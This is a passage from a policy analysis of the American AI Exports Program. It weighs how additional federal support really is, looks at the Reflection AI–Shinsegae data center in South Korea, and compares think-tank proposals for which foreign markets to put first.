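Additionality is the extent to which government support leads to sales that wouldn't otherwise happen. Winter-Levy and Tawil consider it the right test for deciding which companies' deals to support, and CNAS would reserve public money for strategically important exports that the private market wouldn't deliver.

A press release would probably report the designated teams' total sales, which don't measure how much the program increased American exports or reduced dependence on China. Suppose the teams sell $10 billion of technology next year and would have sold $9 billion without the program. The program then added $1 billion to their sales. If $400 million of this came from buyers who would otherwise have chosen an American company outside the program, total American exports rose by only $600 million. If $100 million came from buyers who would otherwise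 have chosen a Chinese company, only that $100 million reduced dependence on China.

Judging the program's effect requires comparing it with existing federal support as well as with no support. The Export-Import Bank guaranteed $66.1 million for a national data center in Côte d'Ivoire in 2025, and the International Development Finance Corporation invested $50 million in Cassava Technologies, an African operator of fiber networks and data centers, in 2024. Consensus Drift cites both deals as evidence that the government already had these tools. A similar guarantee for a designated package may well be decisive, but the bank might have offered it without the program.

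Licenses raise a different problem. IAPS describes the program as an attempt to generalize the May 2025 deals to send chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The government's involvement mattered in those deals because the chips needed American licenses. The November rule gave officials the same kind of influence over Malaysian and Indonesian buyers. If Commerce now speeds up a license for Melati Data, the hypothetical Indonesian company, it may save the sale from a requirement that the department itself imposed three days after designating the packages.

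### The South Korean data center

On 17 March 2026, Reflection AI, a New York startup backed by Nvidia, and Shinsegae Group, a South Korean retail conglomerate, announced a 250-megawatt data center that will reportedly be the largest in South Korea. The Star's *US touts S. Korea data centre deal as win* (2026) reports that the Trump administration called the deal a win for the exports program. The center will use Nvidia servers and serve businesses across the country, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US touts S. Korea data centre deal as win* (2026).

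Winter-Levy and Tawil call the project the first to be marketed as part of the program. Its official status was less clear. Consensus Drift notes that Korean newspapers described it as a program project, while the Wall Street Journal called it a blueprint for what the Commerce Department hoped to support. In April, officials cited it to Axios as an example of how such arrangements could work.

The program's formal benefits cannot have caused this deal, because the companies announced it two weeks before Commerce began accepting proposals and eight months before the first designations. Officials might have helped in other ways, such as by encouraging Shinsegae to work with an American company, but neither the timing nor the official praise is evidence that they did.

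In South Korea, too, the program seems unlikely to produce deals that wouldn't have happened without it. The country is a close ally with a sophisticated technology industry, and American companies such as Amazon already sell cloud services there. If Reflection AI had withdrawn, Shinsegae could probably have found another American partner.

However, a startup may need an official endorsement more than Amazon does, so American support could have made Shinsegae more willing to trust Reflection AI with such a large project. This would benefit the startup, but American exports as a whole might have gained little if Shinsegae would otherwise have chosen Amazon.

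The other argument is that South Korea isn't closed to Chinese suppliers. Chen reported that Huawei planned to sell AI chips there in late 2026, and an early American data center could make it harder for Huawei to find customers. But that report came more than three months after the deal, and it doesn't show that Shinsegae ever considered Huawei. The project therefore looks like useful publicity for the program but weak evidence that federal support changes what buyers do.

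### Deals that need help may be bad deals

Under a stricter test of additionality, the government would support only deals that companies wouldn't make alone, so it may end up with the ones that companies were right to avoid. Winter-Levy and Tawil acknowledge that these deals are the most likely to become "white elephants", expensive projects without a sustainable business behind them.

Suppose an American company considers two data centers in East Africa, each of which would cost $20 million a year to run and finance.

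- The first has customers who would pay $24 million a year. Banks refuse to lend because they fear that a future government might seize it.
- The second has customers who would pay only $8 million a year. Banks refuse to lend because it would lose money.

Neither project would happen without help, so both pass a simple additionality test. Political risk insurance could make the first project viable. A cheap government loan might reduce the second project's yearly cost to $16 million, but the project would still lose $8 million a year, and the lender might never be repaid.

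Officials therefore have to ask why a deal needs help. Winter-Levy and Tawil want companies to identify the specific obstacle, explain how the program's tools would remove it, and answer questions about both claims. This is a better test than the one in Commerce's call, which asked companies what support they would like. Companies would still have a reason to exaggerate the obstacle, but officials could check whether a company had sold the same product in a neighboring country without support, or had signed a contract before asking for help.

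The size of a project matters too. IFP points to a one-gigawatt data center that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had planned in Kenya and that has reportedly stalled. It would have been four times as large as the South Korean project and would have needed many customers in a much poorer country. A small data center for hospitals and ministries might do more to keep a Chinese supplier out, because it would get built and people would use it.

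The government could reasonably support some commercially weak deals. It might accept a loss on a data center that kept a strategically important country from relying on Huawei, much as it pays for military bases that earn nothing. It would then need to decide how much that result was worth. The Export-Import Bank isn't well suited to such deals, because it has to expect repayment.

### Which markets should come first?

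Commerce didn't name any priority countries in the call. Any foreign market is eligible, but the department generally prefers those with demonstrated demand and those where American help could keep out Chinese technology.

The two preferences can conflict. A company can most easily show demand where it already has customers, but it often needs the least help there. Consensus Drift predicts that companies will propose the markets where they already expect to close deals, and that Africa and Latin America will get too little attention as a result.

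Commerce received more specific advice before and after the call, but it wasn't consistent. In its comments, *American AI Exports Program* (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, recommends putting close allies first and names Israel, Ukraine, Japan and South Korea. CNAS would welcome buyers everywhere but concentrate scarce resources on "swing markets", countries where private companies may invest less than American strategic interests and the market's potential would justify.

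| Proposal | Markets to put first | South Korea | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDD | Close allies whose security and export rules match American ones | Yes | Probably not |
| CNAS | Swing markets where private investment falls short | Probably not | Possibly |
| Winter-Levy and Tawil | Large, strategically important countries at risk of becoming locked in to Chinese technology | No | Probably |
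| Commerce's call | None named | Eligible | Eligible |

FDD has different goals. It wants American forces to benefit from allies' technology, such as the AI systems Ukraine has used in combat, and it worries that China will get American technology through foreign buyers. It therefore wants Commerce to review how well each country screens investments and enforces export controls. Malaysia would have trouble passing such a review because of the risk of chip diversion.

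FDD's list makes sense for strengthening alliances but is much less convincing as a way to win markets from China, because American companies can already sell to Japan and South Korea without much help. FDD argues that selling to allies now would also limit China's later growth, which may be true in markets Huawei is trying to enter. But the same effort would probably change more decisions in a country that is seriously considering a Chinese offer.

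Winter-Levy and Tawil focus on those countries and want Commerce to publish a list of them. Consensus Drift suggests compiling it from public information on Chinese development loans, telecommunications networks, data centers and the use of Chinese AI models. The method would also have to separate countries where Chinese companies are gaining ground from those where they are so well established that American help would come too late.

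Governments in these contested markets often want to buy from both sides, so an American team might win one contract without changing the country's overall policy. These markets may also pose greater risks of diversion or nonpayment. A sensible list would leave out countries where those risks were too high, even if a Chinese company was certain to win the contract.

### Why leave the choice to companies?

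The administration has said little about why it didn't publish a list. When the call opened, William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, described it as "inviting American industry to lead", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. Two weeks earlier, he had spoken of exporting AI to "allies around the world". That phrase seems closer to FDD's approach than to the others, but it is consistent with all of them.

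There are some good reasons to let companies choose. They know more than officials about which foreign hospitals, banks and ministries are ready to buy. Winter-Levy and Tawil themselves warn that deals the government initiates can be slow, fit the customer badly and rest on a misreading of demand. A public list could also annoy countries left off it and show Chinese companies where to expect competition.

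Officials may also have remembered the AI Diffusion Rule, which angered allies by sorting countries into groups with different access to chips. Consensus Drift considers this possible explanation but argues that the comparison is mistaken. The rule would have restricted sales, whereas a priority list would offer some countries extra help while the rest could still buy American technology in the ordinary way.

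The essay also considers whether Commerce wanted to assemble a catalog first and choose countries later. The department opened the single-deal route after the pre-set one, which is consistent with this. But if officials already knew which countries they cared about, they could have named them before companies spent months designing packages.

Commerce can still direct its help without a public list, because officials choose which designated packages to promote. The department could accept a package for Japan but put most of its effort into one for Indonesia. It would need priorities to do this well, even confidential ones.

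The target markets of the 33 packages might show such priorities, but the news reports on the designations don't include them. Even a complete list might be hard to interpret, because the International Trade Administration let applicants describe their markets as global, regional or national. A global package would cover both Japan and Kenya without showing where the team expected to sell or where American officials planned to help.
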